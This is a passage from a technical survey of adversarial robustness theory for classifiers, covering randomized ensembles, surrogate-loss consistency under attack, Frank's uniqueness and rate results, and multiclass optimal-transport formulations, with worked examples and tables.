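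A lower surrogate risk also does not ensure fewer errors. Suppose one model gives two positive examples the scores −3 and 1, and another gives them 1 and −3. Each model misclassifies one example, and a mixture that picks either model with equal probability also misclassifies one on average. Averaging the scores gives −1 on both examples, which doubles the error rate but lowers the logistic risk from 1.68 to 1.31. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, constructed a similar case with two linear classifiers under attack. The adversarial risk of a mixture never exceeds that of its worst member, but the averaged classifier in their example has a higher adversarial risk than either member.

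### Why a fixed architecture can still benefit

Neither argument rules out gains from mixing when the network architecture is fixed. The first shows that no mixture can have a risk below V, but if the best single network in the class has a risk above V, a mixture's risk may fall between the two. The second requires the averaged function to belong to the class, but representing the average of two networks generally takes a network about twice as large. Mixing also takes less computation than averaging at prediction time, because the learner runs only one model per input.

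An average of linear functions with bounded weights is itself a linear function with bounded weights, so mixing such functions cannot lower their best adversarial risk under a convex surrogate. Mixing can still lower their adversarial classification risk, though comparing logistic risks would not reveal this. In an example by Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, half the data sits at one point with one label, and the other half is split equally among three points with the other label. The best linear classifier has an adversarial classification risk of 1/3, and an equal mixture of two such classifiers has a risk of 1/4.

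Gnecco Heredia and colleagues call the source of this gain the matching penny gap. For a given example, it is the total weight of the models that the attacker can fool separately, minus the largest weight that it can fool with one perturbation. They proved that

risk of the mixture = average risk of its members − average matching penny gap.

A mixture therefore beats every single model in the class exactly when its average gap exceeds the difference between its members' average risk and the best risk in the class. In the linear example, the average gap is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. With two equally weighted models, the gap at any point is either 0 or 1/2, so all of the gain comes from a single point that holds a sixth of the data.

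A mixture gains little if its models share weaknesses. If one perturbation fools every vulnerable model, the gap is zero, and the mixture is only as good as its members are on average.

### A randomized classifier as an average over thresholds

For two classes, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that some deterministic classifier does at least as well as any given randomized one. The reason is that the error of a randomized classifier is an average over thresholds. Let h_u predict +1 wherever p(x) > u. Then

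R^ε(p) = ∫₀¹ R^ε(h_u) du.

To derive this formula, consider a positive example. The attacker moves it to the point in the ball where p takes its lowest value, p_min, and causes an error with probability 1 − p_min. The deterministic classifier h_u can be fooled when u is at least p_min, which also has probability 1 − p_min when u is uniformly random. For a negative example, the attacker moves to the point where p is highest, and the same argument applies. Since the risk of h_u averaged over u equals the randomized classifier's risk, at least one fixed u gives a risk no higher than that.

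The worst position in the ball is the same for every threshold u, so hiding u from an attacker does not protect the learner. With a mixture of classifiers, however, an attacker who knew which classifier would be used could often do more damage.

For an equal mixture of two models, thresholds below 1/2 give the classifier that predicts +1 if at least one model does, and the other thresholds give the classifier that predicts +1 only if both do. In the example with data at −1, 0 and 1, the first classifier has a risk of 1. The second never predicts +1, because the two models' positive regions do not overlap, and has a risk of 1/2. The average of the two risks is 3/4, which is the risk of the mixture.

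This calculation also shows when randomization can help a restricted class. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues' result implies that random ensembles add nothing if, for any two models in the class, the class also contains a model that predicts +1 on the union of their positive regions and another that predicts +1 on the intersection. Linear classifiers do not meet this condition, because the union of two half-planes is usually not a half-plane. A deterministic classifier can match the random ensemble, but it may need a more complex decision boundary than the class allows.

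With many models or continuous noise, the learner can approximate p by a vote. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) fixes several random draws in advance and takes the majority prediction. For a finite set of perturbations, a number of draws proportional to the logarithm of the set's size is enough to keep the adversarial loss close to a level determined by the randomized classifier. A majority vote uses the threshold u = 1/2, which may not be the best one. With exact probabilities, the majority vote's error is at most twice that of the randomized classifier, because the vote errs only where the randomized classifier is wrong with probability at least 1/2.

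The threshold argument works only for two labels, because it ranks all positions by the single number p(x). Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) study the case of more than two labels in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*.

### Turning scores into labels

Sampling a label changes the error rate but not the surrogate risk of f. Suppose the learner minimizes the adversarial logistic risk and then predicts +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))). A prediction with margin α is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^α), which is the sigmoid loss. The adversarial error of the sampled labels is therefore the adversarial sigmoid risk of f.

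Sampling the predicted label according to the score resolves the counterexample in which f_n has scores of ±1/n on pure label noise. The worst margin in every ball is −1/n, so the error is 1/(1 + e^(−1/n)). It equals 0.731 for n = 1, 0.525 for n = 10 and 0.502 for n = 100, and it tends to the optimum of 1/2. With a threshold at zero, the error stays at 1. A tiny change in the score now barely changes the label probabilities, so sign changes within the ball add little error.

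Sampling causes unnecessary errors elsewhere, even without an adversary. At a single input with η = 0.7, the best logistic score makes the learner predict +1 with probability 0.7. The error is then

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42,

compared with 0.30 for always predicting +1. In general the error is 2η(1 − η), which exceeds the minimum by up to 1/8, at η = 1/4 and η = 3/4. Logistic sampling therefore replaces an inconsistency on some distributions with a different one.

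Sampling from the logistic probabilities is the same as drawing the threshold t from a logistic distribution centred at zero. In the counterexample, only thresholds between −1/n and 1/n cause extra errors, and a random draw rarely falls in that range. At η = 0.7, the best score is 0.85, and the extra errors come from the 30% of draws above that score.

A narrower distribution avoids most of those errors. Let t be uniform between −δ and δ, and let r be the excess adversarial logistic risk of f. A bound on the error follows from Li and Telgarsky's decomposition of the surrogate risk into classification risks at all cut-offs:

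1. The excess r is the integral, over all t, of the excess cost-weighted risk of the classifier that cuts f at t. For a uniform t, the average of this excess is at most r/(2δ).
2. For t between −δ and δ, the costs of both kinds of error lie between 1/(1 + e^δ) and e^δ/(1 + e^δ). Replacing them with equal costs changes the risks by a factor of at most e^δ.

The expected adversarial classification risk of the random-threshold classifier is therefore at most

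e^δ · inf R^ε + (1 + e^δ) r/(2δ).

For δ = 0.1, the first factor is 1.105, so as r tends to zero the error ends up at most 1.105 times the optimum. If δ also shrinks, but more slowly than r, the error tends to the optimum. The bound requires Li and Telgarsky's assumption that the inputs lie in a bounded region.

The table compares the three ways of producing a label. The Gaussian row uses the earlier data with class means of ±1, a standard deviation of 2 and ε = 0.5.

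| Data and score | Threshold at zero | Logistic sampling | Uniform threshold, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise, scores ±1/100 | 1 | 0.502 | 0.550 |
| One input, η = 0.7, best logistic score | 0.300 | 0.420 | 0.300 |
| Gaussian classes, score x/4 | 0.401 | 0.470 | 0.402 |

The averaging argument shows that some fixed threshold between −δ and δ does at least as well as the random one. This agrees with Li and Telgarsky's approach of letting the learner choose the threshold. The only advantage of a random threshold is that the learner doesn't have to search for a good fixed one.

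### Training a mixture against the expected loss

To train a mixture, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues minimize the worst-case weighted loss

sup over x′ of Σ λ_k ℓ(f_k(x′), y),

where λ_k is the weight of model k and ℓ is cross-entropy in their image experiments. For fixed models, this objective is convex in the weights whatever the loss. The difficult part is the attack. They show that finding the best attack on a mixture is NP-hard in general, even for linear classifiers and the zero-one loss.

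They therefore smooth the maximum with an entropic regularizer, which penalizes the attacker for concentrating on a few positions. If the attacker's reference distribution is uniform over m candidate positions with mixture losses L₁, …, L_m, the regularized maximum is

α ln[(1/m) Σ exp(L_j/α)].

This value approaches the largest loss as α tends to zero and the average loss as α grows. For two candidates with losses of 0.5 and 0.7, it is 0.605 at α = 1, 0.643 at α = 0.1 and 0.699 at α = 0.001.

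Their bound on the sampling error contains the factor e^(M/α), where M is the largest possible loss. In the image experiments they set α = 0.001, which makes the bound useless for any realistic M. They also replaced uniform sampling with five short runs of PGD, so the regularizer mostly selected the strongest of the five.

In a two-dimensional simulation with ten random linear classifiers, the best mixture had a strictly lower adversarial risk than the best single classifier once the attack budget ε exceeded 2. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the researchers alternated between updating one of several 18-layer residual networks and updating the mixture weights. The mixtures were just over one percentage point more accurate under attack than a single adversarially trained network. Training took about four times as long for two networks as for one, and twelve times as long for four. The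 researchers reported the better of two runs for each setting and cautioned that the computation required made it difficult to draw precise conclusions.

Midway through training, a mixture of five networks reached 47.6% accuracy under a 100-step attack. The final checkpoint looked better under 20-step PGD but reached only 45.3% under the 100-step attack.

The training loss, cross-entropy, is convex in the scores, so by Jensen's inequality, averaging the networks' scores would have given an adversarial cross-entropy no higher than the mixture's. Averaging would not necessarily have given fewer errors, and it would have required running every network for each prediction. The mixture's gain over a single network therefore does not show that randomness was responsible.

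### Stronger attacks reverse the reported gains

Pinot and colleagues had reported much larger gains for a simpler method, Boosted Adversarial Training. It trains one network adversarially, then trains a second network normally on adversarial examples for the first. The mixture gives the second network a weight of 0.2. Under a PGD attack on the expected loss, the mixture reached 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 40% on CIFAR-100, compared with 42% and 26% for a single adversarially trained network. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 83% to 80%.

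A simple calculation casts doubt on the first figure. An attacker can ignore the second network and attack only the first. If the first network is as robust as the single-network baseline, the mixture's accuracy is at most

0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 100% = 53.6%,

even if the second network never errs. The measured 55% is above this limit, so PGD on the expected loss must have been weaker than an attack on the first network alone.

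Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, identified the cause and tested the mixtures with an attack that tracks the expected error directly. The table gives accuracies in percent on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The limit in the third column comes from the same calculation, with a weight of 0.9 on the first network, about the value Dbouk and Shanbhag found best under PGD.

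| Network | Single network, PGD | Upper limit for the mixture | Mixture, PGD on expected loss | Mixture, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.7 | 51.1 | 61.1 | 40.7 |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.2 | 54.3 | 59.3 | 44.6 |
| VGG-16 | 49.0 | 54.1 | 57.8 | 42.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 51.7 | 56.6 | 61.6 | 47.4 |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9 | 56.7 | 63.9 | 48.7 |

Under the stronger attack, every mixture was less robust than the single network. The same reversal occurred on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the weights, accuracy was always highest with all the weight on the adversarially trained network.

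Maximizing the attacker's surrogate again does not always maximize errors, and with a mixture this mismatch arises even for two classes. Suppose that two equally weighted models have margins of −0.1 and 3 at one position and 0.1 and 0.1 at another. The first position gives an error rate of 1/2 and an expected logistic loss of 0.40. The second gives no errors but an expected loss of 0.64, so an attacker who maximizes the expected loss chooses the second position.

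Dbouk and Shanbhag observed the same effect in experiments. Restarting PGD from ten random points finds perturbations with a higher expected loss, yet it raised the ResNet-20 mixture's measured accuracy from 61.1% to 63.0%. Training methods that make the models' gradients differ can exploit this weakness in the attack. An equal mixture of three networks trained for diversity had 43.4% accuracy under PGD on the expected loss, but 14.9% under the stronger attack.

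Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues also used the expected loss to compute the gradients in their final tests. Their gain of about one point is small enough that a stronger attack could remove it. In theory, mixtures of fixed-size networks can be more robust than any single one, but none of these experiments establishes such a gain. Dbouk and Shanbhag have since derived conditions under which mixtures are useful and proposed a new way to train them.

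## 2024–2026: on which data convex losses still work, and how fast

Most practitioners train a single network instead of a mixture and keep the threshold at zero. This fails with the logistic loss on some distributions, but most earlier counterexamples relied on pure label noise or a few isolated inputs, so the loss might still work on more ordinary data.

Frank (2024) showed that, for data with a density, a convex loss that is consistent without an adversary stays consistent under attack exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique in a certain sense. Frank (2025) bounded how fast the adversarial classification risk falls as the surrogate risk approaches its minimum.

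### When two optimal classifiers count as one

Without an adversary, two classifiers count as the same if they differ only on a set of probability zero, but under attack such classifiers can have different risks. On the pure-noise data, the classifier that always predicts −1 has an adversarial risk of 1/2, and changing its prediction at a single point raises the risk to 1.

Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, proposed a different definition. Describe each classifier by the set of inputs that it labels +1. Two adversarial Bayes classifiers A₁ and A₂ are equivalent up to degeneracy if every (Borel) set E with

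A₁ ∩ A₂ ⊂ E ⊂ A₁ ∪ A₂

is also an adversarial Bayes classifier. In other words, the learner can relabel any part of the region where they disagree at no cost. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy if all adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent in this sense.

Uniqueness fails on pure noise. Always predicting +1 and always predicting −1 are both optimal, and because they disagree everywhere, every classifier lies between them, including some with an adversarial risk of 1.

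Equivalent classifiers can still differ on a noticeable share of the data. In one of Frank's examples, 10% of the data are negative examples spread evenly over the interval from −1/4 to 1/4, and positive examples fill the rest of the interval from −1 to 1. If ε = 0.15, always predicting +1 is optimal and misclassifies the negative 10%.

Relabelling any part of the interval from −0.1 to 0.1 as −1 leaves the adversarial risk at 10%, because every negative example can still reach a point labelled +1 and no positive example can reach the relabelled points. The original and relabelled classifiers are therefore equivalent. But relabelling the whole interval reduces the error on clean data from 10% to 6%, and adversarial consistency does not determine which of these classifiers training will approach.

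### A test on the displaced data

If the data have a density and ε > 0, the following statements are equivalent, as Frank proved:

- The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy.
- All adversarial Bayes classifiers have the same adversarial error on the positive examples, or all have the same error on the negative ones.
- Some optimal attack leaves no mass where both labels are equally likely, so that P*(η* = 1/2) = 0.

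Here "optimal" refers to the zero-one loss, and η* is again the probability of label +1 on the displaced data.

The third statement implies the second by complementary slackness. Every adversarial Bayes classifier is a best response to every optimal attack, so it predicts the likelier label at almost every displaced point where η* ≠ 1/2. If the displaced points where η* = 1/2 have no mass, all adversarial Bayes classifiers agree on the displaced data and err on the same positive examples. The attack is also a strongest attack on each classifier, so these errors make up all of its adversarial error on positive examples.

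The test requires only one suitable attack. If the data in the earlier example, with 70% positive labels, are instead spread over a very short interval, the adversary can move four sevenths of the positive examples away from the rest. This leaves 60% of the data evenly split between positive and negative labels. The attack is optimal because it forces the minimum error of 30%. But leaving the data in place is also optimal and creates no even split, so the distribution passes.

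### Why uniqueness decides consistency

Frank's theorem, published in the *European Journal of Applied Mathematics* in 2025, covers the losses that fail Frank and Niles-Weed's 2023 condition, that is, those with C*_φ(1/2) = φ(0). The loss must again be continuous and non-increasing and tend to 0 as the margin grows, and it must be consistent without an adversary. If the data have a density, such a loss is adversarially consistent for that distribution if and only if the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. The theorem applies to the logistic, hinge, exponential and unshifted sigmoid losses.

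The argument that uniqueness is necessary uses the function η̂ from the minimax proof, which extends η* to every point the adversary can reach. One minimizer of the adversarial surrogate risk has a positive score where η̂ > 1/2, a negative score where η̂ < 1/2 and a score of zero where η̂ = 1/2. Zero is allowed there because C*_φ(1/2) = φ(0).

If the zeros are replaced with scores of ±1/n in any pattern, the surrogate risk still tends to its minimum as n grows, but the pattern determines the predictions wherever η̂ = 1/2. If uniqueness fails, some pattern gives a classifier with more than the minimum adversarial risk, so the functions with that pattern minimize the surrogate risk in the limit without minimizing the classification risk.

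If uniqueness holds, a score near zero incurs a penalty at almost every displaced point, although the penalty shrinks as η* approaches 1/2. The rate bounds below quantify this penalty.

### Gaussian data

For the earlier pair of equal-variance Gaussian classes, with means of ±1, the test settles every budget. If ε is below 1, half the distance between the means, η* equals 1/2 only at the midpoint after the optimal attack. The midpoint has no mass, so the logistic loss is consistent. From ε = 1 upwards the adversary can make the classes coincide, and the test fails. (In the preprint on rates, one line of this example gives the condition for the shifted attack as μ₁ − μ₀ < 2ε. The inequality is reversed there, and the appendix has it the right way round.)

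Gaussian classes with the same mean but different variances behave differently. Suppose the two labels are equally common and both classes are centred at zero, with standard deviation 1 for positive examples and 2 for negative ones. The adversarial Bayes classifier predicts +1 between −b and b. Moving b outward saves positive examples at b − ε and gives up negative examples at b + ε, so at the optimum the densities there must balance:

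p₁(b − ε) = p₀(b + ε).

Frank solved this equation for b and found that the classifier is unique up to degeneracy for every ε. The table gives some values.

| ε | Boundary b | Lowest adversarial classification risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.36 | 0.339 |
| 0.5 | 2.35 | 0.455 |
| 1 | 3.57 | 0.494 |

Far from zero, almost all examples are negative. Predicting +1 only on a wide enough interval therefore misclassifies very few positive examples and still classifies some negative ones correctly. This is slightly better than always predicting +1, however large ε is. Convex losses such as the logistic loss are consistent on these data for every ε, even when the best possible classifier is barely better than a constant one.

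### A distribution that fails at every budget

A unique ordinary Bayes classifier is not enough. In Frank's example, the inputs x are uniform between −1 and 1, and the label is +1 with probability 1/4 left of zero and 3/4 right of it. Without an adversary, the only optimal classifier predicts the sign of x.

Every boundary y between −ε and ε gives the same adversarial risk, 1/4 + 3ε/4. Moving the boundary to the right exposes positive examples at y + ε and protects negative ones at y − ε at the same rate, because both densities are 3/8. These classifiers are all optimal if ε ≤ 1/3. For larger ε, always predicting +1 and always predicting −1 are both optimal. The optimal classifier is therefore not unique for any ε > 0.

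With ε = 0.1, an optimal attack shifts the positive examples between 0 and 0.2 left by 0.1 and the negative examples between −0.2 and 0 right by 0.1. It also moves the other examples out of the interval from −0.1 to 0.1. The two labels then have equal density inside that interval, which holds 15% of the displaced data.

The best logistic score is about −0.88 to the left of this interval, zero inside it and 0.88 to the right. Replacing the zeros with ever finer oscillations of size 1/n leaves the limiting surrogate risk unchanged. However, the adversarial classification risk tends to 0.400 instead of the optimal 0.325, because the adversary can now cause an error on every example it moved into the interval.

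In other cases uniqueness fails only at isolated budgets. Another of Frank's examples has density (1 + x)/6 for negative examples and (1 − x)/3 for positive ones, both on [−1, 1]. For small ε, the best classifier predicts +1 to the left of (1 + ε)/3. For large ε, it always predicts +1. These two classifiers are both optimal only at ε = √(3/2) − 1 ≈ 0.225, so convex losses fail only at that budget. Frank observes that uniqueness often fails at only a few budgets when the labels are not equally common, and leaves a fuller explanation open.

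### A linear bound on the excess error

Consistency does not determine how small the surrogate risk must be for the classification risk to be nearly optimal. The 2025 paper, which appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, addresses this question. Its simplest bound uses Massart's noise condition, but applies it to the displaced data. Suppose some attack that is optimal for φ satisfies

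|η* − 1/2| ≥ α

at almost every displaced point, where α is between 0 and 1/2, and let Δ_α = φ(0) − C*_φ(1/2 − α). If Δ_α is positive, then, as Frank proved,

R^ε(f) − inf R^ε ≤ ((3 + √5)/2) · (R^ε_φ(f) − inf R^ε_φ) / Δ_α

for every function f. The factor (3 + √5)/2 is about 2.618. In ordinary classification, the same bound holds with a factor of 1.

The table gives the constant that multiplies the excess surrogate risk. For data with zero optimal adversarial risk, the last column extends the earlier logistic bound to other losses, with a constant of 1/φ(0).

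| Loss | α = 0 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 | α = 1/4 | Zero-risk data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ-margin | 5.24 | 5.13 | 4.36 | 3.49 | 1 |
| Hinge | no bound | 131 | 13.1 | 5.24 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | no bound | 262 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 2 |
| Logistic | no bound | 13,100 | 130 | 20.0 | 1.44 |
| Exponential | no bound | 13,100 | 130 | 19.5 | 1 |

With α = 1/4, a function whose adversarial logistic risk is within 0.01 of the minimum has an adversarial classification risk within 0.20 of the optimum. As α shrinks, the constant grows like 1/α for the hinge and sigmoid losses but like 1/α² for the logistic and exponential losses. The rates differ because C*_φ has a corner at η = 1/2 for the first two losses and a smooth maximum there for the other two.

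For the ρ-margin loss, the bound holds even with α = 0, so it covers every distribution. Its constant of 5.24 is weaker than the constant of 1 that Frank and Niles-Weed had obtained by a direct argument.

### The proof in three regions

Like the 2023 consistency proof, this proof splits the excess risk into the learner's shortfall on the displaced data and the adversary's shortfall against f. For a positive example that the optimal attack moves from x to x′, it compares the zero-one and surrogate shortfalls in three cases, using a cut-off score β > 0.

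1. **The attack misses no error.** Either f is wrong at x′, or f is right throughout the ball. The adversary has no zero-one shortfall, and the ordinary bound under Massart's condition limits the learner's shortfall with a constant of 1/Δ_α.
2. **The attack misses an error, and f(x′) ≥ β.** As in the earlier proof, the adversary's surrogate shortfall is at least φ(0) − φ(β).
3. **The attack misses an error, and 0 < f(x′) < β.** The score is so close to zero that the learner's surrogate shortfall is at least φ(β) − C*_φ(1/2 − α).

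The proof chooses β so that φ(0) − φ(β) = tΔ_α for some t between 0 and 1. In the second case, the adversary's surrogate shortfall covers the missed error at a cost of 1/(tΔ_α), and the learner's surrogate shortfall separately covers the learner's own errors. In the third case, the learner's surrogate shortfall has to cover both, so the constant is

(1 + 1/(1 − t)) / Δ_α.

Setting the two constants equal gives t² − 3t + 1 = 0, so t = (3 − √5)/2 ≈ 0.382 and 1/t = (3 + √5)/2. Choosing t = 1/2 instead would give a factor of 3.

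Frank leaves open whether the bound can be improved, but a simple example limits by how much. Let both classes have the same uniform distribution on a ball, with 75% of the labels positive, and let the adversary be able to move any point of the ball to any other. A constant score attains the minimum logistic risk of 0.562, and leaving the data in place is an optimal attack with α = 1/4. For large n, functions that take both values ±1/n in the ball have a logistic risk near 0.693 and an adversarial classification risk of 1, compared with an optimum of 0.25. Their excess classification risk is about 0.75/0.131 ≈ 5.7 times their excess logistic risk, so the best possible constant for the logistic loss at α = 1/4 lies between 5.7 and 20.

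For other losses with C*_φ(1/2) = φ(0), the same example gives a lower limit of (1/2 + α)/Δ_α. For the hinge loss, this limit equals (1 + 2α)/(4α), which is also the constant in Awasthi and colleagues' H-consistency bound under Massart's condition.

### Massart's condition must hold after the attack

α describes the data after an optimal attack, not the original data. In the example with label probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4, the original data satisfy Massart's condition with α = 1/4, but every optimal attack creates an even split. The linear bound therefore does not apply to the logistic loss, which is inconsistent in this example.

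Moving the two halves apart changes this. Frank places the inputs between −1 − δ and −δ or between δ and 1 + δ. If ε ≤ δ, leaving the data in place is an optimal attack. The data after this attack then also have α = 1/4, and the constant for the logistic loss is 20. If ε > δ, the adversary can again bring the two majorities together at equal density, and consistency fails.

Making the labels slightly less symmetric can restore consistency without giving a useful bound. Suppose the gap is closed again, ε = 0.1, and the probability of label +1 on the right rises from 0.75 to 0.80. Between −0.1 and 0.1, the displaced positive examples now have density 0.400 and the negative ones 0.375, so η* is 0.516 instead of 1/2. Since η* is now not 1/2 anywhere, the logistic loss is consistent. But α is 0.016, so the constant in the linear bound is about 5,000, and the bound allows an excess error of 0.5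 even when the excess logistic risk is 0.0001.

Frank leaves open which assumptions on the original data guarantee Massart's condition after the attack. The condition fails in many ordinary cases. For equal-variance Gaussians, for example, η* passes continuously through 1/2, so no positive α satisfies it even when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique.

### The general bound

For such data, the amount of mass near an even split determines the bound. Let

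h(z) = P*(|η* − 1/2| ≤ z)

be the share of displaced data whose label probability is within z of 1/2, and let H be the smallest concave function that is never below h. Write r for the excess adversarial surrogate risk of f, and let u = ψ⁻¹(r/6), where ψ(θ) = φ(0) − C*_φ((1 + θ)/2) is the function from Bartlett and colleagues' bound. If C*_φ(1/2) = φ(0) and the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy, Frank proved that

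R^ε(f) − inf R^ε ≤ 6u + 6 · min(1, √(−2e · H(u) · ln(2H(u)))).

When 2H(u) is larger than 1/e, the second term is 6. Since H is continuous and H(0) = 0, the right side tends to zero with r. The proof uses the same three regions, but lets the cut-off β depend on η* and averages over its values. Frank describes the factor 1/6 inside ψ⁻¹ as an artifact of the proof.

A cruder argument gives a bound that is easier to interpret. Choose any z > 0. At displaced points where η* is more than z away from 1/2, the three-region comparison holds with α = z. The other points have total mass h(z), and each contributes at most 1 for a missed error and 2z for the learner's own shortfall. Therefore

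R^ε(f) − inf R^ε ≤ 2.618 r/Δ_z + (1 + 2z) h(z).

This inequality also proves the sufficiency half of the consistency theorem, without requiring a density. As r tends to zero, the first term disappears for any fixed z, and the second can be made as small as we like if h(0) = 0.

The earlier Gaussian data, with means of ±1, a standard deviation of 2 and ε = 0.5, show how the bounds compare. After the attack, the means are ±0.5, and h(z) is concave and close to 6.19z for small z. For the logistic loss, Δ_z is close to 2z², so the second bound is approximately

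1.31 r/z² + 6.19z.

The best z is proportional to the cube root of r, and so is the resulting bound.

Some functions come close to this limit. One example equals the optimal score x/4 except where |x| < w, where it alternates rapidly between tiny positive and negative scores. Its excess logistic risk r is about 0.0010w³, because the mass of this window shrinks in proportion to w and the typical value of (η* − 1/2)² in proportion to w². Its excess adversarial classification risk is about 0.193w, which is again proportional to the cube root of r.

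| Excess logistic risk r | Excess error of the constructed function | Bound from splitting at z | Frank's general bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.019 | 0.070 | 1.86 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.0042 | 0.015 | 0.71 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0009 | 0.0032 | 0.26 |

The general bound is uninformative in the first two rows because no function can have an excess error above 0.60 on these data. The bound shrinks roughly like the fourth root of r, up to a logarithmic factor, so it is not tight in this example. With the hinge loss, the same calculation gives an excess error proportional to √r, which Frank's bound matches up to a logarithmic factor.

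The constructed functions show that, although the logistic loss is consistent on these data, reducing the worst-case excess error tenfold requires reducing the excess surrogate risk a thousandfold. With the ρ-margin loss, a tenfold reduction in excess surrogate risk would reduce the guaranteed upper bound on the excess error tenfold.

### Higher dimensions and finite samples

For one-dimensional data with a density, Frank found a procedure for identifying all adversarial Bayes classifiers up to degeneracy. Each is equivalent to a classifier whose positive and negative regions are intervals longer than 2ε. If the class densities are continuous, each boundary must also satisfy a balance condition like the one for b above. This often leaves only a few candidates, whose adversarial risks one can compare directly.

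Less is known in higher dimensions. Frank proved that every adversarial Bayes classifier is equivalent to one whose positive region is a union of ε-balls, and also to one whose negative region is such a union. These conditions do not narrow the candidates to a short list, and Frank leaves open a fuller understanding of uniqueness.

The test based on the displaced data still works in any dimension if an optimal attack is known. For example, suppose two equally common Gaussian classes have the same spherical covariance, and attacks have Euclidean length at most ε. The optimal attack again moves the means toward each other, and η* equals 1/2 only on the hyperplane halfway between them. This hyperplane has probability zero, so the logistic loss is consistent whenever ε is less than half the distance between the means.

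The theorem does not cover the training set, which has no density. Suppose the set contains a positive and a negative example less than 2ε apart, and every other example is more than 2ε from both. The pair then behaves like the earlier two-input example, and the adversary can cause errors on both examples while the logistic risk on the training set tends to its minimum. The best classifier would get one of the two right under attack, so in a training set of n examples each such pair can add 1/n to the adversarial error. Consistency on the full distribution does not rule this out, because it concerns functions that minimize the population risk. Frank also leaves open how the rate bounds combine with the error from estimating that risk on a finite sample.

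## 2022–2026: more than two classes and cross-entropy

With two labels, a single number η describes the uncertainty at a point, and the proofs of duality and consistency rank points by η. Image classifiers choose among ten, a hundred or a thousand labels, so the uncertainty at a point is a list of probabilities, which has no natural order. Only some of the binary theorems still hold in this setting.

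### Classifiers that output probabilities

In *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022) studied the zero-one game for K classes. The learner may assign any probabilities p₁, …, p_K to the labels at each point and draws its prediction from them, so its probability of error on an example with label y is 1 − p_y. They proved that this game has no duality gap.

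For a finite dataset, the adversary's problem is to sort the examples into groups. Each group G contains at most one example of any class, and the ε-balls of its members share a point, to which the adversary moves them all. It may split an example's mass among several groups, and an example may also form a group alone. If every member contributes the same mass w(G), the learner is right on a mass of at most w(G) at that point, however many members the group has. The value of the game is therefore

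1 − min Σ w(G),

where the groups must use up the mass of every example. With two classes the groups are pairs and single examples, and the formula reduces to the earlier ½(1 − D) when the labels are equally common. Matching problems that involve K distributions instead of two are called multimarginal optimal transport.

The adversary sometimes does better by merging examples in smaller groups. Suppose that three of six equally weighted examples can meet at one point, but each could also pair with a different one of the other three. If the adversary moves the trio together, the learner can still classify four of the six correctly, but if it forms three pairs, the learner gets only three right. The search therefore has to consider combinations of up to K examples, and García Trillos and colleagues warn that standard algorithms can require too much computation when there are more than four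 classes.

The learner's problem has a similar form. For each example z, let g(z) be the lowest probability that the classifier gives to the true label anywhere in the ball around z. At the common point of a group the probabilities add up to at most 1, so

Σ g(z) ≤ 1 over the members of every possible group.

Conversely, any non-negative numbers g(z) that satisfy these constraints come from a classifier. At each point, the classifier gives each label a probability equal to the largest g(z) among the examples with that label that the adversary can move to the point, and it assigns any leftover probability arbitrarily. The learner's problem of maximizing the average of g(z) is a linear program. Its dual is the adversary's grouping problem, so the two problems have the same optimal value.

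Proving that an optimal classifier exists is harder for general distributions. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2023) proved in *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification* that a Borel measurable optimal classifier exists and forms a saddle point with some attack. With two classes, almost every threshold on p₁ then gives an optimal deterministic classifier. They note that deterministic classifiers may do worse than probabilistic ones with more than two classes.

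### The minimax argument for cross-entropy

Neural networks turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which can produce any list of positive probabilities. We can therefore let the learner choose p directly. Under cross-entropy, the payoff is

L(p, P′) = Σ_y ∫ −ln p_y dP_y′,

where P_y′ is the displaced distribution of class y. The payoff is convex in p, because −ln is convex, and linear in the attack. Standard minimax theorems start from these two properties but also need compactness and semicontinuity. In d-dimensional space the W∞ balls are convex and compact, in the sense of weak convergence. The obstacle is that −ln p_y can be infinite and can jump from point to point, so a tiny change in the attack may change the payoff abruptly. A short argument gets around this:

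1. Restrict the learner to continuous functions p that give every label at least some positive probability everywhere. The loss is then bounded and continuous, so the payoff varies continuously with the attack.
2. Apply Sion's minimax theorem, which needs only one of the two players' sets to be compact. The order of play makes no difference in the restricted game.
3. Against any fixed attack, continuous functions come arbitrarily close to the best measurable one. The adversary can therefore force the same risk on a learner who may use any measurable function, and the restriction costs nothing.

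The best response to a fixed attack is to predict the true label probabilities at each displaced point, as *Adversarial Example Games* (2020) also shows. Strong duality therefore reads

lowest adversarial cross-entropy = largest H(Y | X′) that the adversary can achieve,

which extends the earlier identity for the logistic loss to any number of classes.

This argument shows that an optimal attack exists, but not that an optimal p does. For a finite dataset, an optimal p is easy to find, because the learner maximizes the average of ln g(z) under the same group constraints as before. The objective is strictly concave, so the optimal values g(z) are unique. For general data, attacks can place mass in infinitely many ways, and a proof has to define p well at all the points they might use. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025)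 extends the theory beyond the zero-one loss. One of its lemmas uses Ky Fan's minimax theorem to exchange the order of play at a single point and characterize the learner's best probabilities there.

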